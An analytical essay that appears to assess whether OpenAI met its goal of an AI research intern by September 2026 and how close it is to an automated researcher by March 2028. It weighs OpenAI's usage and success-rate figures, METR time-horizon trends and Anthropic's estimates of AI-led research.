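On the livestream, Altman also said it was plausible that models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. His post on X was similar, with small discoveries in 2026 and possibly big ones in 2028.

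Nine days later, on 6 November, OpenAI published a revised forecast in *AI progress and recommendations*. OpenAI expected AI to be able to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems in "2028 and beyond" would be able to make "more significant discoveries", though it said it could be wrong.

In the November version, the predicted discoveries were smaller and the confidence was higher. Both versions could come from the same beliefs, since anyone should be surer of a very small discovery than of a small one. But the November version is harder to refute, because "more significant" than "very small" is a low standard and "2028 and beyond" has no end. The livestream version is better to test because it gives a year and a size, though a vague one.

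A discovery in 2026 would also not show that OpenAI had built its intern, because making discoveries and automating research are separate achievements. A model can find a new result after a person has chosen the problem, and an intern can be very useful without discovering anything, by running experiments that somebody else designed.

The November post addressed the March 2028 goal more directly when it described how much of the work was already done. OpenAI wrote that systems that could beat the smartest people in hard intellectual contests "seem more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". Taken literally, this means only that the systems were somewhere past halfway. OpenAI gave no scale for the distance, so quoting the 80% alone would make it seem more precise than it is.

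The remaining part could also be the slowest. Contest problems are clearly stated and answers are judged quickly, but a researcher has to find a problem worth solving and may work on it for weeks before learning whether the approach was any good. OpenAI's date leaves almost 29 months for this, from the November post to the end of March 2028, which is nearly as long as the 32 months between GPT-4's release and the post.

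### How OpenAI has described the March 2028 goal since

Pachocki discussed the automated researcher again in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, in The Decoder, summarised the plan as a group of agents that could work independently on complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics. Pachocki compared it to having "a whole research lab in a data center".

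In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) set out a plan for the whole company and described the March 2028 goal by how much research AI would do. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report on the company's use of AI in research, described the system again.

| Date and speaker | What AI does by March 2028 | What people do | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
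| October 2025, Pachocki | delivers "larger research projects" autonomously; "fully automated" | choose which pursuits to follow | a goal; "may be quite wrong" |
| March 2026, Pachocki | solves complex problems independently in many fields | stay "in charge", set the goals | the company's plan |
| June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | "a significant fraction of our research" | work "in tandem" with AI | "internal belief"; "may" |
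| September 2026, OpenAI | advances deep learning and alignment (making AI follow human intentions and values) | supervise | "strong progress" |

The date is the same in every description, but the June and September ones omit the words "fully automated" and "autonomously". The Decoder concluded in June that OpenAI was backing away from fully autonomous research by 2028, but left open whether the reasons were technical or social (*OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*).

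There is a good case for that conclusion, because a company can have AI do a significant fraction of its research without having an automated researcher. It could give thousands of agents tasks that take a few days each, while its staff plan the projects, connect the results and decide what to try next. The word "may" weakens the statement further.

Pachocki's spring interview makes the September wording look weaker too. According to The Transcript Desk, he distinguished an intern from a "truly autonomous researcher" by the supervision each needs. He said people who want to build something larger with an intern still have to supervise it and supply the overall vision. By that standard, an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" still sounds like an intern, though a more capable one.

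The counterargument is that OpenAI never planned to leave people out. When asked on the October livestream what would give people meaning once AI did much of their work, Pachocki said people would still choose "what pursuits we're chasing." He repeated in March that people should be in charge. "In tandem" and "under human supervision" could just be a more prominent restatement of this condition for readers worried about losing control.

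OpenAI also kept the name of the goal. In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki still listed "Build an automated AI researcher" first among the company's three aims. Later that month, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (Chen, 2026) that models able to do "self-sustained research" were one of the big goals of OpenAI's research. He is unlikely to have described an aim that the company had dropped. The October statement was hardly firmer than the later ones, since Altman had warned that OpenAI might totally fail.

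Much of the disagreement is about what "supervision" means. A doctoral student needs a supervisor to finish a thesis, whereas a bank trader's supervisors are there to prevent disasters, and the trader could work without them. An automated researcher could fully meet the October goal under the trader's kind of supervision, but would fall short if it needed the student's kind.

In September, OpenAI seems to have meant mainly the trader's kind. It wrote that it had not yet worked out a safe way to reach "aligned, full RSI". The same day, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that the main challenge of automating AI research was keeping people part of the process, rather than "getting there". He appears to have expected the capability to come and the limits to be deliberate.

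The June sentence is harder to explain in this way. Altman and Pachocki did argue from values around it, writing that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". But they presented the sentence itself as a belief about what fraction of the research a system may do by March 2028. If they had expected a system that could do nearly all of it and had decided to keep people involved, they could have written that. This gives some reason to think they were less sure of full automation than Pachocki had sounded in October.

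Suppose that in March 2028 AI does 60% of the hours of research at OpenAI, in pieces of a few days each, and people turn the pieces into projects. The June belief would have come true, and OpenAI could probably also claim an automated researcher that works under human supervision. But OpenAI would have missed the goal it set in October 2025, because no system would be delivering larger projects by itself.

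OpenAI has probably kept the same ambition, but it has given itself easier ways to declare success. The October description is the fairest standard for judging the company because it came with the date, it is the most specific, and OpenAI referred back to that announcement when it claimed to have reached the first goal.

Some journalists have described a harder goal than the one OpenAI set. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, expected original scientific research "from start to finish". OpenAI has not explicitly promised either. A person could give a system a broad goal, such as making training more stable, and let it choose the narrower questions. That system would fit Kahn's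 description, and people would still be in charge. But a system that carried out a large project on a question someone else had chosen would also meet the October goal.

### Whether OpenAI had defined the intern in advance

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *We now have an AI research intern* that Altman told developers the same thing on 29 September. In the September progress report, OpenAI defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

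Neither Pachocki nor Altman gave that definition on the October livestream. Pachocki said the intern would meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers and use a large amount of computing power. He did not say what kind of task it would do or how long a person would need for the same work.

Before the deadline, in the March 2026 interview that The Decoder reported, Pachocki had already described the intern as a system to which one could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The rest of the definition also resembles what he said that spring on Unsupervised Learning. He expected a system in 2026 that could carry out a specific technical idea or an instruction to run an evaluation differently, but not one that could simply be told to improve a model's capability or solve alignment. He thought OpenAI had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together.

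OpenAI had settled on the length of the tasks about six months before the deadline, so it did not invent the definition after seeing the result. By then, though, it had five more months of experience than in October and a better idea of what it could achieve. It may have had that length in mind earlier, since in its November 2025 post it expected systems that could do tasks of "days or weeks" soon, although a few days is at the easy end of that range.

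How ambitious the definition was depends on the starting point. If "a few days" means three working days, or 24 hours, OpenAI had to extend the time horizon almost fivefold from the five hours that Pachocki gave in October 2025, doubling it about every four and a half months. But OpenAI wrote in its November post that AI could do software tasks that take a person "more than an hour". Starting from one hour, the horizon would have had to double about every two months. The November figure is probably the better guide to research work, because contest problems are self-contained, while software engineers usually have to work with code that others wrote.

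The September definition also leaves out acceleration, the effect Pachocki had emphasised in October. An agent that completed a three-day task would meet the definition even if its work took three days to check and so saved no time. Another agent could speed up the whole laboratory by fixing hundreds of small bugs a day, yet fail the definition because it never completed a task of more than an hour. OpenAI did address acceleration in September, but as an impression that many of its staff had, separate from its definition of an intern.

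Altman's "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" are also missing. That hardly affects whether the goal was met, because an intern that needs less hardware is better. The lack of a success rate is more serious. A system that completes one in ten three-day tasks and a system that completes nine in ten can both do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but only the second would be much use to a researcher who had to rely on it.

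## Judging whether the research intern goal was met

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the goal, it published a lot of data on how much its staff use agents. It published much less on whether the agents can do tasks of that length, which is the hardest part of the definition to meet.

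### What would count as evidence

A task is well defined if the person who sets it can say beforehand what a good result would look like. For example, "find out why this training run crashed" is well defined, but "find a better way to train models" is not. To satisfy this clause, OpenAI would have to show that its agents regularly complete such tasks across the range of work its researchers do.

The clause about human direction mostly makes the goal easier to meet. A system still fits the definition if a person chooses the task, corrects the agent along the way and judges the result. The goal sounded more demanding in March, when OpenAI was aiming for an "autonomous" intern, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). In practice, the important question is how much direction the agents need, because an intern who takes up a day of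 a supervisor's time to do a day's work is no help. The best evidence would be the number of minutes researchers spend instructing, correcting and checking an agent for each task it completes.

If "a few days" means two to four working days, the task would take a skilled researcher 16 to 32 hours. The natural test is how often a system completes tasks of that length. But the definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that only occasionally completed a three-day task would still meet it.

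### Running time and spending

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday. One agent running day and night for each member of staff would produce almost the same figure. The total also includes subagents, which agents start to handle parts of their tasks.

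Kahn wrote in Fortune that the agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran. An agent that spends an afternoon on a wrong idea adds as much to the total as one that spends it fixing a serious bug. A new model that did the same work twice as fast would be a better intern, but it would halve the figure.

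OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of agents at the API prices it charges outside developers. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the report, gives a median of $601 a day in mid-August, up from zero in the first week of January. The holidays may partly explain the zero. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over eleven times the median. The heaviest users therefore probably account for much of the running time, and a typical researcher would have had fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

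Spending can rise without any increase in work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that median daily spending climbed steeply from late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If Astra cost more per token than earlier models, its price would explain some of the climb. Spending rose again in the autumn, and by October the median was $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. OpenAI named shifts to more expensive models as one possible cause of the autumn rise, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

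These numbers are good evidence that researchers find agents worth using, though the researchers do not pay for them. The numbers reveal little about what the agents can do, because a researcher might spend $600 on one difficult task or a hundred easy ones.

### Why agent time is not speed

The main reason to want a research intern is the speed-up Pachocki hoped for, but the September definition does not require a speed-up. OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", and a simple calculation shows why.

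If agents made half of research work ten times faster and the other half stayed at its old speed, research that used to take one year would take 0.55 years, with 0.5 for the unchanged half and 0.05 for the faster half. Research as a whole would then go 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if agents did their half instantly, it would go only twice as fast.

More generally, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Agents ten times as fast as people would have to do about 75% of the work to make research go 3.1 times faster. Supervision reduces the gain. In the first example, if instructing agents and checking their results took a tenth of the original year, the whole would go only about 1.5 times faster.

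The formula assumes that people do the same research as before, but agents also let them try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, which would produce better results in the same time. It also assumes that the steps happen one after another, whereas researchers can work on one project while an agent works on another. The formula is still a useful corrective to the 3.1 figure, because agents cannot easily shorten some of the slow steps in AI research, such as waiting for a large model to train.

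The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of research done. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI counts only people who run experiments, and it found that the increase was correlated with the use of Codex. But its available computing power had also "grown significantly since 2025", so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. The count also leaves out how large the experiments were and whether anyone learned anything from them. Experiments that take little effort are easier to run carelessly, so their average value may have fallen.

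OpenAI's researchers also contributed code faster, but this is a weaker sign of progress because agents can write a lot of code that nobody needed. OpenAI itself describes such figures as easy to gather but hard to interpret. METR (2026) similarly finds that claims of AI speeding up the development of better algorithms across the field are credible, but that the size of the effect is hard to determine.

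OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November, included a survey that gives a rough idea of the size of the speed-up. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team with 60% of its people and its agents is worth as much as the full team without agents, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with them. That is far below 3.1 and coincidentally close to the 1.8 in the example. Only 101 people answered, the trade was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Still, even half that gain would have fulfilled Pachocki's hope of a meaningful speed-up.

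### Which research tasks people give to agents

OpenAI sorted its agents' output with a classification of AI research work from Epoch AI. It has six phases:

- deciding what to work on
- designing ideas and specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training and evaluations
- analysing results
- communicating findings and decisions

Use grew in every category between January and August. In January, most of it was coding for research and infrastructure. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since become notably more common. High-level planning remained a minimal share of use.

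OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which gives more weight to work that takes more text. Writing a large program takes many thousands of tokens, whereas a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence. Planning would probably be a small share of the tokens even if agents made all the important decisions. OpenAI gives better evidence that they don't when it says directly that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An intern doesn't have to do either, so the small share of planning doesn't count against the research intern goal, though it matters much more for the goal of an automated researcher.

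Some of the most persuasive evidence in the report is about technical support. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical questions also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. Researchers would be unlikely to stop asking colleagues for help if the agents' answers didn't usually work. Fixing a broken experiment is also a well-defined task, because the experiment either runs afterwards or doesn't.

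But this is help with small problems, and OpenAI presents the link to agents as something colleagues report. A researcher who gets an answer in five minutes instead of an hour has saved time, but the task would not have taken several days.

### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked them to do. It ran the classifier on a random 2% of conversations between 1 January and 31 July, according to a reader discussion of the report on OpenAI's LessWrong post. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and success rates had generally risen in several of these groups.

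OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, this method would give a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Researchers may abandon a failing conversation without recording the failure, which would make the published rate too high, or take a good result and leave without comment, which would make it too low. The exclusion also favours tasks with clear outcomes. That is reasonable for judging an intern that has to do only well-defined tasks, but the same rates would probably overstate how well agents do in research generally.

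The time estimates are another source of error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its own estimates are closer to the pace of a new hire or an outside contractor than to that of a professional who knows the job well. If OpenAI's estimates have the same bias, some of its "eight-hour" tasks would take its own staff only a few hours.

The most important limitation OpenAI reported is that, over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Kahn described these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, but the hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. An agent might finish such a task in twenty minutes.

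A count of interventions does not measure how long each one took. Approving a plan takes a few seconds, while explaining why an experiment was badly designed can take an hour. The count also covers only successes, although a researcher may spend just as long trying to rescue a task that fails. The count does show that the agents were often more successful with help than alone. If more than half of the successes involved an intervention, the overall success rate was more than twice the rate of unaided success. The goal's definition allows human direction, so the overall rate is the relevant one for judging the claim.

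In November, OpenAI published newer success rates, which count tasks completed without intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October in the two-to-four-hour group, and from 13% to 35% in the four-to-eight-hour group. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so these rates should not be combined with the earlier ones in a single series.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they assigned to agents. This could matter substantially because success rates vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models and serving them to users. If researchers split their requests equally between these two types, the average success rate would be 52%. If they moved to four monitoring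 tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. But to raise the average by 23 percentage points this way, they would have to shift about 43% of all their requests from coding to monitoring. Better choices about what to delegate probably explain some of the rise since March, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

### How close the evidence comes to "a few days"

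The success rates in the text of the September report stop at tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day. So do the November rates that EconoTimes and The Rundown AI reported. OpenAI's sampling method is also badly suited to longer tasks. A researcher may spread a task of several days over several conversations, and a random 2% sample would include both halves of a two-conversation task only once in 2,500 cases.

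On 29 September Altman repeated the claim at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads research on the later stages of training models, spoke after him. According to Constantin, she said OpenAI's models were completing more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

Patwardhan's figure is very close to the 35% that OpenAI later published for tasks of four to eight hours. She was probably describing the same group of tasks, in which case her claim and the November rate are one piece of evidence. Doing a day's skilled work alone a third of the time is impressive, but nearly two thirds of these tasks failed or needed help. They are also shorter than tasks that take a few days.

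The November rates can be extended to longer tasks, but only roughly. Each group covers tasks twice as long as the one before. In October, doubling the length reduced the success rate from 46% to 35%, or by about a quarter. The estimates in the last two rows of the table assume that each further doubling reduces it by the same proportion, and the March estimates do the same.

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
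|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 8 to 16 hours (extrapolated) | 7% | 27% |
| 16 to 32 hours (extrapolated) | 4% | 20% |

On this assumption, agents working without help in October could do about a fifth of the tasks that take a person two to four working days. A more pessimistic assumption is that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. Doubling a task's length would then square its success rate, and the rate for the longest group would be 1.5%. But the same assumption gives a rate of 21% for tasks of four to eight hours in October, when the actual rate was 35%, so it seems too pessimistic. Longer tasks could still be harder in ways that don't appear within a single day, such as having to notice on the third day that a choice made on the first was wrong.

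The October rates come from just after the deadline, but Patwardhan's statement suggests that they were similar in September. The success data in the September report end in July. If Willison is right about when staff gained access to Astra, OpenAI had published almost no data on how often its best model succeeded when it announced that it had an intern.

There is other evidence that OpenAI's models can do long tasks. Patwardhan also said that the models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians had presumably spent much more than a few days on many of these. An open mathematical problem is also a very well-defined research task. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI. The company withdrew three manuscripts the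 next day because of a sign error and revised others, but most of the collection remained.

If "research" includes mathematics, these results go well beyond the definition. But OpenAI wanted the intern to speed up its own AI research, where an agent has to work with a large body of existing code, use expensive hardware and interpret noisy results. A system that can prove a difficult theorem may still be unable to improve a training method over three days of work. The 25% success rate on code for serving models shows how uneven these abilities are.

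In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This more informal test roughly matches what most people would understand by "research intern", and Brown is well placed to judge. But he was stating a preference, and someone might prefer a fast agent that fails half the time to a person who takes a week. Brown also works for the company that had promised such a system by September.

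### The objection that OpenAI graded itself

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and then announced success. The article accepts that the metrics are probably accurate, but says nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to judge its results favorably, since it sells Codex, the agent it is evaluating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* had raised the same concern in July about OpenAI's figures on employees' use of Codex. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with AI, later repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays to illustrate how more capable models make more work worth doing. A reader of that essay could easily mistake running time for productivity, as Kahn did.

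OpenAI published its methods and limitations alongside its results. It called its measurements preliminary, explained what it had excluded, and disclosed that computing power had grown. It also reported that agents still needed a lot of steering, which a company that only wanted publicity could have left out. OpenAI argued that it and its competitors should be required to track publicly how far AI is automating AI research. A new employee who described being cautious about acceleration introduced the report on LessWrong and asked readers which charts were helpful or harmful and what else the company should measure.

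OpenAI's disclosures are a good answer to the charge that it hid the weaknesses in its evidence, because most of the criticisms of the figures start from facts it disclosed. They are a weaker answer to Gear Live's point about checking, because the conversations are private and outsiders can't find out how often the classifier was wrong just by knowing how it worked. OpenAI could let an independent group regrade a sample of the conversations without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and publish how often the two disagreed. METR has already assessed AI-assisted research at Anthropic from the inside, so this kind of access is feasible.

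Gear Live proposed a different test: whether better models arrive faster than before. Faster releases would be good evidence of acceleration, but they would not show whether OpenAI has a research intern. Models could arrive faster because the company bought more chips, and even an excellent intern might make little difference if a shortage of chips was limiting the research.

### A verdict on each clause

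OpenAI has met the clause on well-defined tasks. Its agents do a wide range of them, their success rates rose considerably during the year, and researchers now ask agents for help with many technical problems they used to take to colleagues. Meeting the clause does not require equal skill at everything, and a human intern would also be better at watching a training run than at writing the code that serves a model to millions of people.

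The agents also meet the definition's requirement of working under human direction, though almost any useful agent would. The evidence on interventions shows that directing agents on longer tasks still took real effort in the first half of 2026. By October, agents were completing many more of these tasks alone. OpenAI has not shown how much of a researcher's time the remaining tasks take.

The system has probably met the clause on tasks of a few days, but OpenAI has not demonstrated this for AI research. A system that completes a third of day-long tasks without help can almost certainly complete some three-day tasks, particularly with a person to correct it, and the definition requires no more than that. If the definition required the intern to complete most of the three-day tasks a researcher gave it, the published evidence would suggest that OpenAI missed the goal, at least for unassisted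 work.

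## Judging progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028

Even if a person sets the overall aim, an automated researcher has to choose which questions to pursue along the way, keep a project going for weeks or months, and judge whether its results are any good, all of which an intern can leave to people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view in November that "humans are still central to AI development", though the company had described its progress towards March 2028 as strong. Most of the evidence for testing that description comes from outside the company, and it covers the length of tasks much better than the quality of judgement.

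### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates each task's length from the time skilled people take to complete it. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 50%.

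The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs for the task. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals one quarter. If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *k* is below 1, the curve is flatter and the fraction is smaller.

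A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary between tasks. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending the trend to March 2028

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6, its successor two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

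Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Sceptics of the trend should take into account that people who knew the measure well had recently underestimated progress.

METR (2026), published in January, estimates that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. Opus 4.6 was released in early February 2026, about 785 days before the end of March 2028. At the faster rate, that is enough time for six doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks. At the slower rate, it is enough for four doublings, which would raise the horizon to about 190 hours, or just under five working weeks. The confidence interval for the 12-hour starting point runs from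 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours at the slower rate would give two working weeks, and starting from 66 hours at the faster rate would give two working years.

The starting value is less certain than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) found that noise in the task lengths may inflate the best models' horizons. Correcting for it might cut them by 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

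These errors shift the dates less than they seem to. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the faster rate would move any date by about five months. A change in the growth rate would shift the dates much more, and ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of bias in that rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the doubling time could be wrong.

Another problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range during the period that produced the faster doubling time. Claude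 Opus 3 handled tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Some of the recent speed may therefore be an artefact of the scale. However, the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 happened well above 30 minutes and was faster than either trend, which is evidence against relying too much on this explanation.

### From tidy tasks to real research work

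METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check. Real research work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is enormous. He compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the reconstruction gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratio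 to 33.

The success rates OpenAI published in November allow a partial check. The October rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through these rates, placed at the logarithmic midpoints of the two groups (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The March rates give 51 minutes and 13 minutes. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies.

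On this calculation, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real work doubled about every five months between March and October, a pace between METR's two rates. Naam is right about the level but probably too pessimistic about growth at 50%. His case is much stronger at 80%, where the calculation shows hardly any improvement in seven months. OpenAI's agents seem to have become more capable of long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to run projects alone, because one early mistake can waste weeks of later work.

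OpenAI's figures may understate what its agents can do. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, and some of what they ask for may be impossible for a person too. The November rates also don't count a task as a success if someone intervened, even for ten seconds. METR's tasks have the opposite bias, since people have completed most of them.

The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach projects of different sizes. The last column starts from 2.2 hours in mid-October 2026.

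| Size of project | Hours of human work | METR's tasks, doubling every 130.8 days | METR's tasks, doubling every 196.5 days | OpenAI's own tasks, doubling every 130.8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for three weeks | 120 | April 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| One person for six months | 1,000 | May 2028 | July 2029 | December 2029 |
| Five people for a year | 10,000 | July 2029 | April 2031 | February 2031 |

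Pachocki's "larger research projects" could refer to any of these rows. On METR's tasks, AI would be able to do a three-week project before the deadline at either rate, but would just miss the deadline for six months of one person's work at the faster rate. On OpenAI's own tasks, it would reach even the three-week project about seven months late. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a team's project usually divides into parts that several agents could do at once, and METR does not treat easily divided work as one long task.

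METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's account of the findings, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the results may take months to arrive and people may disagree about whether the choice deserved a reward.

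Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. That standard is demanding, but it is roughly what people mean by delivering a project.

### How much research AI already does

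Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The share of research led by AI is growing very quickly. If it followed an S-shaped curve and rose from 1% to 26% in six months, the same pace would take it to 90% around February 2027. That projection assumes that the remaining work is of the same kind, which is unlikely because companies hand over the easiest work first. By the time AI leads three quarters of the research, the remaining work would include more of the planning and judging that models do badly. Ratings by models also depend on how well those models identify who made the important decisions in a piece of work. They may well credit an agent that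 wrote most of the text over a person who made one good suggestion.

The figure still matters for the weaker June version of OpenAI's goal. If leading 26% of the work counts as "a significant fraction" of research, a rival with comparable models reached that point a year and a half before the deadline.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main finding of METR's inside study of Anthropic is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

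This is the best reason to think the table's dates are too late. If the doubling time had halved to 65 days from February 2026 onwards, the horizon on METR's tasks would pass 1,000 hours in March 2027, a year before OpenAI's deadline. But the acceleration is in the benchmark index, and horizons may not speed up by the same factor. Outsiders are also limited in how well they can check the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

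Anthropic's statements have been somewhat more cautious. In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI had made internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it.

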